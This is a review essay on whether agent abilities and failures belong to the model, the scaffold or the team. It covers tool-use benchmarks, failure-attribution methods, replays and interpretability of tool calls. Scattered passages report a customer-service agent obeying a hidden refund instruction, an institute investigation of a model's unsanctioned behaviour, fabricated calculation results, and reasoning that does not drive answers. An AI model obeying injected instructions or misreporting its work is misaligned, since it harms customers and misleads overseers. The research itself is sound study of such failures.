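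*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) avoided that last problem by generating puzzles at random. In each puzzle, a series of rules may flip a yes-or-no answer. The model receives the rules found so far, together with 32 new examples, and has to find the next rule. To do so, it must undo the flips that the known rules made. An answer is reversed only if an odd number of those rules flipped it. With 127 known rules, about half are switched on in each example, so the model has to make some 2,000 checks (½ × 127 × 32), and a single mistake in an example reverses its answer.

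With 15 known rules and no tools, GPT-5.6 Sol found the next rule in 10 of 10 attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 in 6 of 10. With 127 known rules, each model succeeded in 3 of 100 attempts. When the models could write and run code, they succeeded in 50 of 50 and 49 of 50.

Koplow and colleagues used two smaller models to test whether writing a program helped simply by making the models think more clearly. After a model had found a rule with the help of code, the researchers left its program and the output in the text but stopped it from running anything more. On the next rule, both models did no better than guessing, even with three chances to revise, so they needed the computer to run the program.

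The ability to find the 128th rule therefore belongs to the model and the code interpreter together, much as the ability to multiply large numbers belongs to a person with pencil and paper. The model determines what to calculate, and the interpreter carries out thousands of steps without error. Either "Opus 4.8 can solve these puzzles" or "Opus 4.8 can't solve these puzzles" can be a fair summary of an experiment, depending on whether the model had an interpreter.

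### When the designer knows the test

A scaffold can provide tools that are useful for almost anything, such as a code interpreter, but it can also contain what its designer knows about a particular test. This is a concern with ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, built a general agent that used the same code and prompts for these games, mazes and command-line tasks. This agent scored lower than one written for ARC-AGI-3, even with GPT-5.6 Sol as the model.

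The specialized scaffold contained no rules or solutions for the games. It gave the model instructions for organizing its work by level and attempt, and it managed restarts. Rodionov added only the restart feature to the general agent. A player has to send the command RESET after losing a game, which was already in the general agent's description of the games. Rodionov had the scaffold send the command automatically and told the model not to send it. This closed between 34 and 60 per cent of the gap.

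Whoever writes such a line of code has already decided what the agent should do after losing any ARC-AGI-3 game. This helps much less than knowing how to win one, but the agent no longer has to work out that step itself. The general agent's score is therefore better evidence of how well a model copes with unfamiliar games. The same caution applies to the public runs of the video game Pokémon, where different models had different aids, and a model that got further may simply have had more help.

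Some help is general. Rodionov also told the agent to stop and report whenever it had difficulty, and a script then prompted it to continue. This raised its average score on the ARC games by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and its settings. The runs also cost more, so the agent may have done better partly because it spent longer on each game. More information sometimes hurt performance. Agents using GPT-5.5 did worse in a maze after seven practice mazes than without any practice.

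### Two reviews on the unit of analysis

Two long works from 2026 address whether an ability belongs to a model or to the larger system. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) starts from Donald Norman's idea, which Hutchins shares, that a tool changes the task a person has to do. A shopping list, for example, changes the shopper's task from recalling what to buy to recognizing it.

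Zhou and colleagues apply this to scaffolds. A store of notes lets a model pick out a relevant fact instead of producing it from its training. Written procedures give it steps to follow so that it doesn't have to invent them each time, and fixed formats for using tools save it from improvising how to use them. In the shop example, the note "always run the tests before finishing" replaces a planning problem with an instruction to follow.

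They describe the boundary between agent and environment as a design choice that affects performance, and leave aside whether the larger system thinks. This is reasonable for engineers, who can move work across the boundary by rewriting the scaffold. An evaluator has less freedom, because once someone has built an agent, its model either can or can't find the 128th rule without an interpreter.

Zhou and colleagues also say that many of the largest gains in reliability come from changing a model's surroundings, not the model. But changing the model can matter just as much. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in the same scaffold raised the score on software tasks from 49 to 73 per cent.

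van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, point out that an ability missing from a model alone may appear once a scaffold surrounds it. Their example is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, so they have to work out what their partners know and intend. An old model, GPT-4-turbo, reached about half the maximum score when the scaffold made it reason explicitly about its partner's beliefs and then check its proposed move. Without these steps, it made fatal errors in every game.

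In Hanabi, the scaffold only asked for reasoning and checking, and the model did both, whereas in the puzzle with 127 rules the interpreter did calculations that the models couldn't do reliably. If GPT-4-turbo can spot a bad move when a scaffold tells it to look for one, it already has the knowledge it needs but doesn't routinely use it unprompted. Van Duijn and colleagues similarly remark that there is a thin line between being unable to reason about others and not doing so spontaneously.

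They also report evidence that habit is not the whole problem. When asked directly what the players should do next, even the best model got fewer than 40 per cent of these joint-planning questions right. GPT-4-turbo reached only half marks with the scaffold, which is consistent with a model that has some of the knowledge it needs but often fails to use it.

### Do scaffolds matter less as models improve?

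Better models plausibly depend less on the scaffold, and some results support this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* finds that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 34 to 54 per cent on software tasks, depending on the scaffold, while the later Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 scored between 73 and 78. High scores leave less room for improvement, but this explains only part of the difference, because the best scaffold eliminated 30 per cent of the older model's failures under the worst scaffold and only 16 per cent of the newer models'.

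The comparison is still uneven because it covers six scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only three for the newer models, and those three don't include the one on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lowest. A wider selection might have included a scaffold on which Opus scored poorly.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. The scaffolds' success rates differed by no more than 8 percentage points, and all but the largest difference could have been due to chance. But the amount of text the models processed per solved task varied up to 40-fold.

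Starace (2026) published the prediction before collecting any data, then tested it directly in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning, with three attempts at each question. One scaffold was ReAct. The other two made the model plan first, and one of them also had it rate its own progress.

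The prediction failed. When runs spoiled by a software fault were excluded, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions varied by 28 points between scaffolds, and that of the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied by 22. But GPT-5.5, another leading model, varied by only 6, so sensitivity to scaffolds depended more on the model's family than on its capability. Part of the 28 points may come from the tools, because the ReAct scaffold browsed the web differently from the other two. Half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty were also missing some runs.

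Starace's results also suggest why other researchers found that the effect shrinks. On the easier questions, Opus 4.7's score varied by only 3 points between scaffolds. A strong model can solve easy tasks in almost any scaffold, so on any fixed set of tasks the choice of scaffold should matter less as models improve. It can matter again when researchers and customers move on to harder tasks. In the Terminal-Bench table, Claude Opus 5's score varies by 27 points between scaffolds, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's varies by only 6 because it solves so few of the tasks in any scaffold.

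As models improve, the best scaffold for them may also change. GPT-6 Astra did best on those tasks in PI, which has only four tools, at $4.66 a task. In DeepSeek Harness, which has 26 tools, it scored 8 points lower and cost $19.94 a task. PI suits GPT-6 Astra partly because the model usually sets its own time limits on commands, which Kimi failed to do when its image editor got stuck.

### From a score to a claim

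GPT-6 Astra scored 60 per cent in PI, which shows that the model can contribute what those tasks demand when a scaffold runs its commands. But it scored between 49 and 54 per cent in the three other scaffolds that Li and colleagues tried with every model, so its PI score can't be assumed to hold in another company's scaffold.

Low scores are even weaker evidence about a model alone. Claude Opus 5 solved 30 per cent of the tasks in PI but 57 per cent in OpenHands, so an evaluator who had tested it only in PI might have taken 30 per cent for its limit. To claim that a model can't do something, an evaluator has to try several good scaffolds, and the claim is still provisional because somebody may write a better one.

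A claim that one model is better than another requires a lead that holds when the scaffold changes. On the Terminal-Bench tasks, GPT-6 Astra's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro holds across scaffolds, but its lead over Claude Opus 5 doesn't. Public leaderboards often can't provide this evidence. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) examined 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. It found so many model-scaffold combinations missing that analysts can only partly separate the effects of models from those of scaffolds.

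Testing every model in one standard scaffold makes comparison more orderly but doesn't solve the attribution problem. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that six leading models scored within 5 points of each other on a coding test in a standard scaffold. On a different coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent in one scaffold and 34 per cent in another. A ranking of the six models is useful to someone who will run them in that standard scaffold, but differences of a few points could easily reverse in another.

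Claims about what a model can do unaided require tests without tools, such as the puzzles with 127 known rules. Even those scores depend on the wording of the prompt and the form of the answer. For example, some models could write a program for the Tower of Hanoi but could not list the moves. If a scaffold contains advice written for the test, its score reflects both the model and the advice writer's knowledge of the test. A customer with a different kind of task would have to supply similar knowledge about that task.

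## When an AI agent fails, which part explains the failure?

GPT-6 Astra's 60 per cent in PI measures how the agent usually performs over many tasks, so it can't explain why the agent failed on a particular one. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of a shop's refunds right in one scaffold and 60 per cent in another. The shop can use those figures to choose a scaffold, but they don't explain why a particular refund was wrong, because the worse scaffold usually works and the better one sometimes fails.

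To explain Tuesday's refund, we need the record of that run, including what the model read, what it did and what its tools returned. We also need a claim about what would have happened if part of the run had been different. The record may show that the model read an outdated policy and then paid the wrong amount, but it can't show whether the model would have paid the right amount after reading the current policy.

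### Naming the agent and the step

Many failures now involve several agents working as a team. In one run, a team had to count the films that two rankings shared. At step 12 an agent called WebSurfer fetched the correct table for one ranking. At step 16 another agent, Assistant, compared the two lists but left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth, and counted the film below it instead. The team passed on Assistant's mistake at step 19, when it answered five films instead of six.

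The run comes from Who&When, the collection of 184 failures from 127 teams in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). A program generated most of the teams, and their runs last at most ten steps. One team was built by hand, and its runs last up to 130 steps.

Zhang and colleagues call a mistake *decisive* if correcting it would have turned failure into success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that agent i made at step t, replace it with a correct action, leave the earlier steps alone and adjust the later ones so that they are correct too. This gives a new run, τ′. The mistake is decisive if

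Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If a run has several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts as the cause. Taken literally, this rule selects the first mistake of any kind, even a harmless one, because correcting it and then doing everything right leads to success. The people who labelled the runs instead looked for mistakes serious enough to cause the failure, and Zhang and colleagues admit that seriousness can be subjective.

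Three experts labelled the cases, taking 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours. Each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of the cases, and they discussed these until all three agreed. The labels are therefore based on what the experts thought would have happened, not on reruns.

The researchers then had the model GPT-4o look for the same mistakes in three ways. It either read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first apparent mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The table averages the results over both kinds of team, and over tests with and without GPT-4o being given the correct answer to the team's task.

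| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best method for finding the step barely beat guessing, and reading the whole log did worse than guessing.

### Why is the step harder to find?

A run has more steps than agents, so there are more ways to be wrong about the step than about the agent. A judge can also name the right agent for the wrong reason. WebSurfer made more of the decisive mistakes than any other agent in the hand-built team, so a judge that often blames WebSurfer will often name the right agent, even when it picks the wrong step.

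A mistake may also come a step or two before the action that does the damage. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent decides to refund at one step and issues the refund at the next. A judge who blames the second step identifies the right agent but the wrong step. In the hand-built team's logs, GPT-4o found the exact step about 4 per cent of the time when it read the whole log, but came within five steps 43 per cent of the time. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the exact steps.

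Results have since improved. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the three methods with three newer models. Repeated halving found the right step in 32 to 38 per cent of runs, but reading the whole log still found it in only 15 to 18 per cent. Their method first works out which earlier results each step used, then follows suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. With GLM-5.2, it identified the right agent in 72.3 per cent of runs and the right step in 52.7 per cent.

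Deng and colleagues found 80.3 per cent of the faulty steps in a newer collection, Who&When Pro, where each failure comes from an error injected at a known step. But injected errors can be easy to locate without understanding the failure. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that in one of the collection's eight text systems, the agent's written reasoning almost always stops at the injected error. In that system, choosing the last step with any reasoning, regardless of what it says, is right 99.7 per cent of the time.

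Xu and Gao also examined a collection that mixes injected errors with errors agents made themselves. A simple classifier that looked at the words of one step at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, at 50.3 per cent. On the agents' own errors, the classifier scored 20.0 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 54.5 per cent. A method's accuracy on injected errors is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on the failures that an agent's owner has to explain.

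### Replaying a run with one change

If the agent's surroundings can be restored, an investigator can test what would have happened:

1. Restore everything to its state just before the suspect step.
2. Change one thing, such as a message, a tool's result or an instruction.
3. Let the agent continue from there, many times.
4. Do the same without the change, and compare how often each version succeeds.

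The part an investigator tests depends on what they change. Replacing a tool's result tests the tool, editing the text the model reads tests its instructions or memory, and switching to another model tests the model. Shah's list of possible changes includes all three.

The fourth step matters because models generate text partly at random, so a failed run may succeed on a second try with nothing corrected. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) took 62 failures from a simulated back office of an online shop. They restarted each run at a random step, repeated the agent's original action and let the agent continue. The agent succeeded in 27.7 per cent of these reruns. Without this control, an investigator would credit many of those successes to whatever correction they had just made.

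They then asked 13 models to read each failed run and replace one action. They scored each replacement by the success rate of five continuations with it, minus the success rate of five with the original action. In one run, the agent had to pay a customer compensation for late deliveries and send an email about it. The shop's automatic check found fault only with the email. The models disagreed about what to change, and these were three of their choices:

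| Change | Successes with it | Successes without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a better email (step 43) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
| Look up an order first (step 34) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| Pay a different refund (step 42) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

The third change replaced a refund that was already correct. The second change probably helped, but five continuations each with and without it are too few to be sure. If three successes were distributed at random among the ten runs, all three would be in runs with the change one time in twelve.

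The run could be rescued at at least one later step as well as at an earlier one, so "the step that caused the failure" may not be a single step. Canale and Soulis point out that a successful repair needn't undo the original mistake. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about where runs had gone wrong, but ranked eighth at repairing them. Grok 4.7 ranked first at repairs, raising the success rate by 51.3 points on average, though the differences among the 13 models were too small to rank them reliably.

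Restarting a run can also make a harmless step look like the cause of a failure. Suppose an agent greets a customer at step 1, wrongly decides on a refund at step 2 and pays it at step 3. Suppose also that it would make the wrong decision half the time. If we restart from step 1, the agent also makes the decision again, so the failure rate falls from 100 per cent to 50 although the greeting was harmless. Restarting from step 2 has the same effect, while restarting from step 3 has none. Shah's rule is to blame the latest step from which restarting still makes a clear difference, which here is step 2. We could also rule out step 1 by comparing a restart from there with one that keeps the original greeting.

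The method works best in simulation, because some real actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Canale and Soulis also kept only failures that the agent tended to repeat, so their results provide little evidence about one-off failures caused by bad luck.

Replays can rule out an explanation as well as support one. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed an incident from a test in simulation, adding more and more information that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of the unsanctioned behaviour did not change, even though the model, when asked directly, more often said that the behaviour would do harm.

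### Two mistakes that hide each other

The simulated shop sets traps for its agents, including an outdated policy and a second customer with the same name. Suppose an agent falls into both. It works out the compensation from the old policy, then pays it to the wrong person. Suppose also that it repeats whichever mistake we leave uncorrected. Twenty replays of each version might give these results:

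| Correction | Successes |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Policy only | 0 of 20 |
| Customer only | 0 of 20 |
| Both | 18 of 20 |

Either mistake is enough to make the run fail, so correcting only one does not prevent the failure. An engineer who tests one change at a time will conclude that neither mistake matters, just as removing one of two interchangeable parts of a scaffold makes each part seem unimportant. Who&When's definition corrects the later steps as well, so it attributes the failure to the policy mistake, which came first. If a different agent chose the customer, that agent gets no blame and nobody fixes its mistake.

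Sometimes two mistakes cause a failure only in combination, as when one agent calculates the wrong amount and a second fails to check it. Correcting either mistake is then enough to prevent the failure.

Testing pairs of changes would reveal mistakes that hide each other, but the number of runs grows quickly. A 40-step run has 780 pairs of steps, and continuing the run five times for each pair takes 3,900 runs. In practice, someone has to read the record first and choose a few steps to test. Five of Canale and Soulis's 62 failures could not be repaired by any of the 13 models with a single action, and some of those five may have had more than one independent cause.

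### When nobody checks the whole

A team of agents sometimes fails even though each agent does its own job reasonably well. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams made of copies of the same model. In the main task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient.

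It couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even a perfect choice of 27 patients to treat would cost

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. The basic team had a manager who divided up the work and eight programmers who couldn't message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

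Srinivasan and colleagues suspected *diffusion of responsibility*, in which people in a group each leave a problem to someone else. They had a model read the records and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, found that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Over all five models, a single agent caught 24.1 points more of the cases than a team. Comparing only runs that were alike in testing reduced the difference to 18.4 points. Taking account of discovery as well reduced it to 16.8, and of attempted fixes to 3.9. The three behaviours together account for 84 per cent of the gap:

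(24.1 − 3.9) ÷ 24.1 ≈ 0.84

This calculation can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. Most of the reduction comes from attempted fixes, and agents that try to fix a program may also have put more weight on safety from the start.

The researchers got better evidence by changing the setup themselves. When they told the manager to put one programmer in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change anyone's code, the team caught 26.4 percentage points more of the cases. A written safety specification added 15.2 points, apparently by making the programmers more cautious, since it hardly affected testing or discovery. Using both added 31.8 points. Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat.

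The explanation is less certain for other tasks. When the agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, the team with Mythos Preview did only 3 points worse than the single agent, while the other models' teams did 12 to 17 points worse. Opus 4.7 was the only model for which diffusion of responsibility consistently accounted for part of the gap.

The same model did much better alone, so it would be a mistake to blame it for the sepsis failures. No single programmer is clearly at fault either, since each had instructions to write one piece. We could blame the manager for not assigning anyone to check the work, and changing the manager's instructions did help. But "nobody tested the finished program" is a fact about all nine agents, and we can't establish it by examining one of them.

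The 26-point gain from a safety lead also supports Hutchins's 1995 claim about organization, because the researchers changed who was responsible for what and kept the same model and tools.

### When each agent works for someone else

Srinivasan's agents all worked towards the same result. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each serve a different person but have to share something. They built 77 scenarios of four kinds, in which the agents shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. They compared teams of agents to a single coordinator that served everyone, usually running each scenario 20 times for each arrangement.

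With a shared computing budget, the coordinator using Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. A team of separate agents achieved 30 per cent when its members could exchange messages and 7 per cent when they couldn't. Larger teams also had a higher share of idle agents. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66 per cent of the agents did something in teams of four, compared with 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

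The clinic was fully booked, so fitting in an urgent patient meant moving someone else's appointment. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5's team succeeded with 70.2 per cent of patients and its coordinator with 84.6 per cent. Poor communication doesn't seem to fully explain the team's failures. In 80 per cent of them, some agent had all the facts by the end, and in 57 per cent, the agent handling the booking had them before its last action and still didn't book the patient in time.

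Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent in the team to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, the team's success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the coordinator. Much of the clinic's problem was therefore a habit we can describe in each agent separately. Similar instructions might also have improved the coordinator's results.

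Some failures in the group orders can't be described that way. One person asked for something that affected the others, such as only a side dish, and an agent then placed the order for everyone. In 94 to 99 per cent of the team's completed runs, someone had sent the request to the ordering agent, but that agent had read it in only 47 to 67 per cent. The sender had passed on the request, and the ordering agent may have followed every message it had seen. To explain the failure, we have to know that the ordering agent paid before the other agent's message reached it.

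The researchers tested this by rerunning failed orders. When they changed nothing, Opus 5's team honoured the request in 45.5 per cent of the reruns. When only a lead agent could pay, the figure was 47.4 per cent, so the lead agent made almost no difference. Without the unchanged reruns for comparison, it would have seemed to fix nearly half the orders. When the ordering system refused payment until the buyer had read its waiting messages, the figure was 73.1 per cent. The same rule raised Sonnet 5's figure from 30.3 to 62.3 per cent, with no change to the model.

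## What can a model's internals explain about an agent that uses tools?

Paliskara and colleagues explained the wrong group orders from the messages, without looking inside any model. But messages can't explain why a model that has read everything it needs still makes a poor choice.

*Interpretability* researchers look for that explanation inside the network. A model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer changes the numbers, and the last one gives a score to every possible next word. Researchers look for *features*, which are patterns in the activations that represent something, such as a request being in French, and for the pathways through which features affect the output.

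A researcher can read a model's activations by training a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to detect particular information in them. The researcher can also change the activations and see whether the output changes, either by copying in some activations from another run (*activation patching*) or by adding a chosen pattern (*steering*). Changing the activations gives stronger evidence, because a probe may find information that the model never uses. Neuroscientists stimulated the neurons in the monkeys' touch cortex for the same reason.

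### A calculator and a notes file

Suppose a club secretary asks an agent what 1,847 name badges would cost at last year's price. The model requests the club's notes file, and the scaffold opens it and returns the line "badges £2.36 each". The model then sends 1847 × 2.36 to a calculator, which returns 4358.92. The model's reply gives the cost as £4,358.92.

Someone who could record and change all the model's activations might learn why it opened the file instead of guessing a price, and why it used the calculator. They might also learn whether it simply copied the calculator's result or compared it with its own rough estimate.

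Researchers studying the model's internals would not learn how the agent worked out the product, because the calculator did that. The model's activations would be the same whether the calculator used long multiplication or looked the answer up in a table. The activations also can't explain why the price in the file is £2.36. The price entered the model only when the scaffold opened the file, so the activations may show that the model read this figure, but not that the treasurer swapped two digits when typing £2.63.

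### Why did the model call a tool?

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) found that changing one verb in a prompt could reverse a model's decision about whether to call a tool or reply in text. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, began a tool call when asked to "write" a function but replied in text when asked to "discuss" the same function. They collected 500 pairs of prompts in which such a change reversed the decision.

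They then copied activations from the "write" run of each pair into the "discuss" run, one layer at a time. At layer 24, copying the activations from the end of the prompt made the model begin a tool call in every test case. The average difference between the two kinds of run at that point gives a single pattern, μ:

μ = average of (h_write − h_discuss)

Adding μ to the activations in the "discuss" runs raised the rate of tool calls from 0 to 100 per cent, and subtracting it from the activations in the "write" runs lowered the rate from 100 per cent to 0.

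After rescaling, the same pattern, μ, also controlled calls to web search, database and email tools. It was less reliable in long customer-service conversations with many tools, where subtracting it stopped 36.7 per cent of the calls and adding it produced a call on 70.0 per cent of the turns where the model would have replied in text. A random pattern of the same size changed at most 1.5 per cent of these decisions.

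The scaffold is also part of the explanation. Its prompt contained instructions, a description of the tool and a template showing how to write a call. Given a neutral request, the model called the tool with probability 0.85. The probability fell to less than one in a million without the template and was almost 1 with only the template. Verbs such as "discuss" work mostly by suppressing the tendency the template creates. The club's agent may therefore have used the calculator because its scaffold made calling a tool the default and nothing in the secretary's request suppressed it.

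Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tried to change which tool a model calls. They averaged the activations from two or three requests for each tool, then steered the model from one tool to another with the difference between the two tools' averages. In eight models, this switched the call to the intended tool in 56 to 78 per cent of the pairs they tested. On one set of real tools, it worked only about a third of the time.

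Reading the activations was less informative than steering. A program given only the request could identify the right tool about as well as one that read the activations, so the activations may have reflected only the request's topic. Steering also left much of the model's behaviour undetermined. When Wu and colleagues steered the model towards a calculator on a request to translate "hello" into French, it called the calculator to evaluate `translate('hello', 'fr')`.

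*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) notes that a tool exists only in the prompt and has no direct encoding in the model's weights, the numbers learned during training. Activation steering still increased or reduced tool use in all five models tested. It was less effective at preventing tool calls when the model needed outside information.

Experiments on a model's internals can sometimes show whether the model or the scaffold is at fault. *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) examined cases where models chose the wrong tool from a list. Moving the right tool to the top of the list corrected only 18.2 per cent of these failures, and listing it twice corrected 16.7 per cent. The researchers could push the model towards a tool, right or wrong, by making it draw more heavily on that tool's description. The scaffold had already given the model the right tool's description,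 so the fault was mainly in how the model used it.

An internal change can improve a model's score without repairing a fault. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) studied models that could call a tool, ask a question, answer directly or decline. One intervention corrected 107 wrong decisions but reversed 52 of the 93 right decisions it was applied to, for a net gain of 55. It changed something that affects the decision, but the researchers had not found a fault that could be removed without doing other damage.

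### Does the model trust the result?

The club's agent repeated what the calculator returned. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how often models do this. They gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems and a tool for running code, then secretly altered the numbers it returned. On average, the models gave the altered number as their answer in 35.5 per cent of cases. The rate was nearly as high, 33.5 per cent, on problems the models had solved correctly without the tool.

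In three of the models, a probe could distinguish altered results from genuine ones almost perfectly. The activations therefore contained a signal that something was wrong, even though the models often repeated the wrong number. The same signal may not be present for harder calculations, because the models could solve about 85 per cent of these problems unaided and may have compared the results with their own estimates. Some of the alterations also reversed the sign of the answer, which a probe might detect even if the model had no precise estimate.

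Six models adopted the altered numbers 40.2 per cent of the time when the tool supplied them, but only 1.8 per cent of the time when the user did. The two conditions differed in other ways, including whether the model had access to the tool.

A change to the scaffold can prevent many of these errors. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) altered one tool result in each of a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 72.4 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and to 81.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Both models returned to 100 per cent when the scaffold required them to check their work before submitting it. The check was especially effective here because the problems were easy and calling the tool again returned the true value.

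An optional check helped much less than a compulsory one. When Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi let the models consult fresh copies of themselves, the models did so in only 7 of 54 trials with an altered result. The weights were the same with and without the compulsory check, so they alone can't explain why an agent caught or missed the error.

Sometimes a model reports the result of a calculation that no tool performed. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a case in which ClimateGPT-70B wrote a program and gave an answer of 1.5 × 10⁶. When the researchers ran the program, it returned the correct answer, 5 × 10⁻⁶. To find such an error, an investigator has to run the program or check the tool's own record.

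### What paper adds to a simple machine

Studying the model in more detail may not fully explain the club's agent, because some abilities depend on something outside the part we are studying. The standard example in computer science is a machine that checks whether every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket, as in `(()())` but not `(()`.

A *finite controller* reads one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Its only memory is its current state. Suppose it has 100 states, and we give it runs of opening brackets of every length from 0 to 100. There are 101 runs, so at least two of them must leave it in the same state, say the runs of 37 and 62.

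Now we add 37 closing brackets to each sequence. The brackets then match in the first sequence but not in the second. The controller was in the same state before it read the same 37 symbols, so it must give the same answer for both and be wrong about one of them. A controller with more states will also fail, but at a greater depth.

A controller with only a few states can check whether brackets match if it has a pencil, an eraser and unlimited paper. It makes a mark for each opening bracket and erases one for each closing bracket. The brackets match if it always has a mark to erase when it needs one and no marks remain at the end. After 62 opening brackets, we could examine the whole controller without finding the number 62, because the count is on the paper. Hutchins made the same point about Turing's clerk, whose paper was part of the system that calculated.

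### A theorem about written steps

Most current language models are *transformers*, which have a different limitation. A transformer reads all the available text at once, so it can count brackets throughout, but its fixed number of layers limits how many steps that depend on one another it can do in each run. If it writes an intermediate result, it can read that result on the next run.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how much this adds in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). They assume that the network stays the same size however long the input is. For an input of n symbols, the network stores each value in a number of binary digits proportional to log n. About 20 digits are enough to number every position in a text of a million words, but far too few to hold the whole text. Their model also simplifies how a real transformer combines information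 from different positions.

*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes what they proved, here and in earlier work:

- *Without written steps*, such a transformer can solve only problems that we can state in a logic built from "every", "some" and "most". For example, it can determine whether most of the brackets in a text are opening ones.
- *With written steps*, its power depends on how many it may write. If the limit is a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P. These are the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is itself a polynomial in n.

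A shell game illustrates the difference. A pea is under one of five cups, and a list gives n swaps of two cups. Complexity theorists conjecture that no transformer of fixed size can find the pea in a single run for every n, but this is not part of the theorem. If the transformer writes down which cup holds the pea after each swap, every step is easy. A finite controller needs only five states for this game, because it reads the swaps one at a time.

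The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. It also doesn't account for errors, which matter over thousands of steps, and real models can read only a limited amount of text. In practice, writing out steps seems to help with calculation. On Yang and colleagues' arithmetic problems, one Qwen model solved 68.8 per cent without a tool, while the version that reasons in writing first solved 91.1 per cent. Some of this gain may come from differences in how the two versions were trained.

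The ability to find the pea in a long shell game belongs to the transformer together with the text it writes. For most purposes, it is harmless to say that the model can follow the pea, because the model wrote the text itself, whereas the club's notes came from someone else. But this is misleading if a customer turns off written reasoning to save money, or if the scaffold deletes the line that says where the pea is. A researcher who studied the activations from a single run might also find only how the model handles one swap.

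### Is written reasoning a working part or only a report?

A model might also write reasoning that appears to support its answer but didn't produce it. Researchers can test for this by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes such an experiment on two versions of a model from different stages of training. The researchers chose ten problems that both versions could solve without written reasoning, then gave both versions reasoning that had led to a wrong answer. One version gave that wrong answer on all ten problems and the other on seven.

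The supplied reasoning clearly affected the answers, although neither version needed any reasoning to solve these problems. We can't estimate from ten selected problems how often this happens, but they show that written text can control a model's answer even when the model can find the right one without it.

Conversely, in Yang and colleagues' experiment with altered tool results, one of the smaller Qwen models often worked out the right number in its reasoning but then gave the tool's wrong number. In 73.0 per cent of the runs in which it gave the wrong number, its reasoning mentioned the correct value. Reading that reasoning would have revealed the error, but the reasoning didn't determine the answer.

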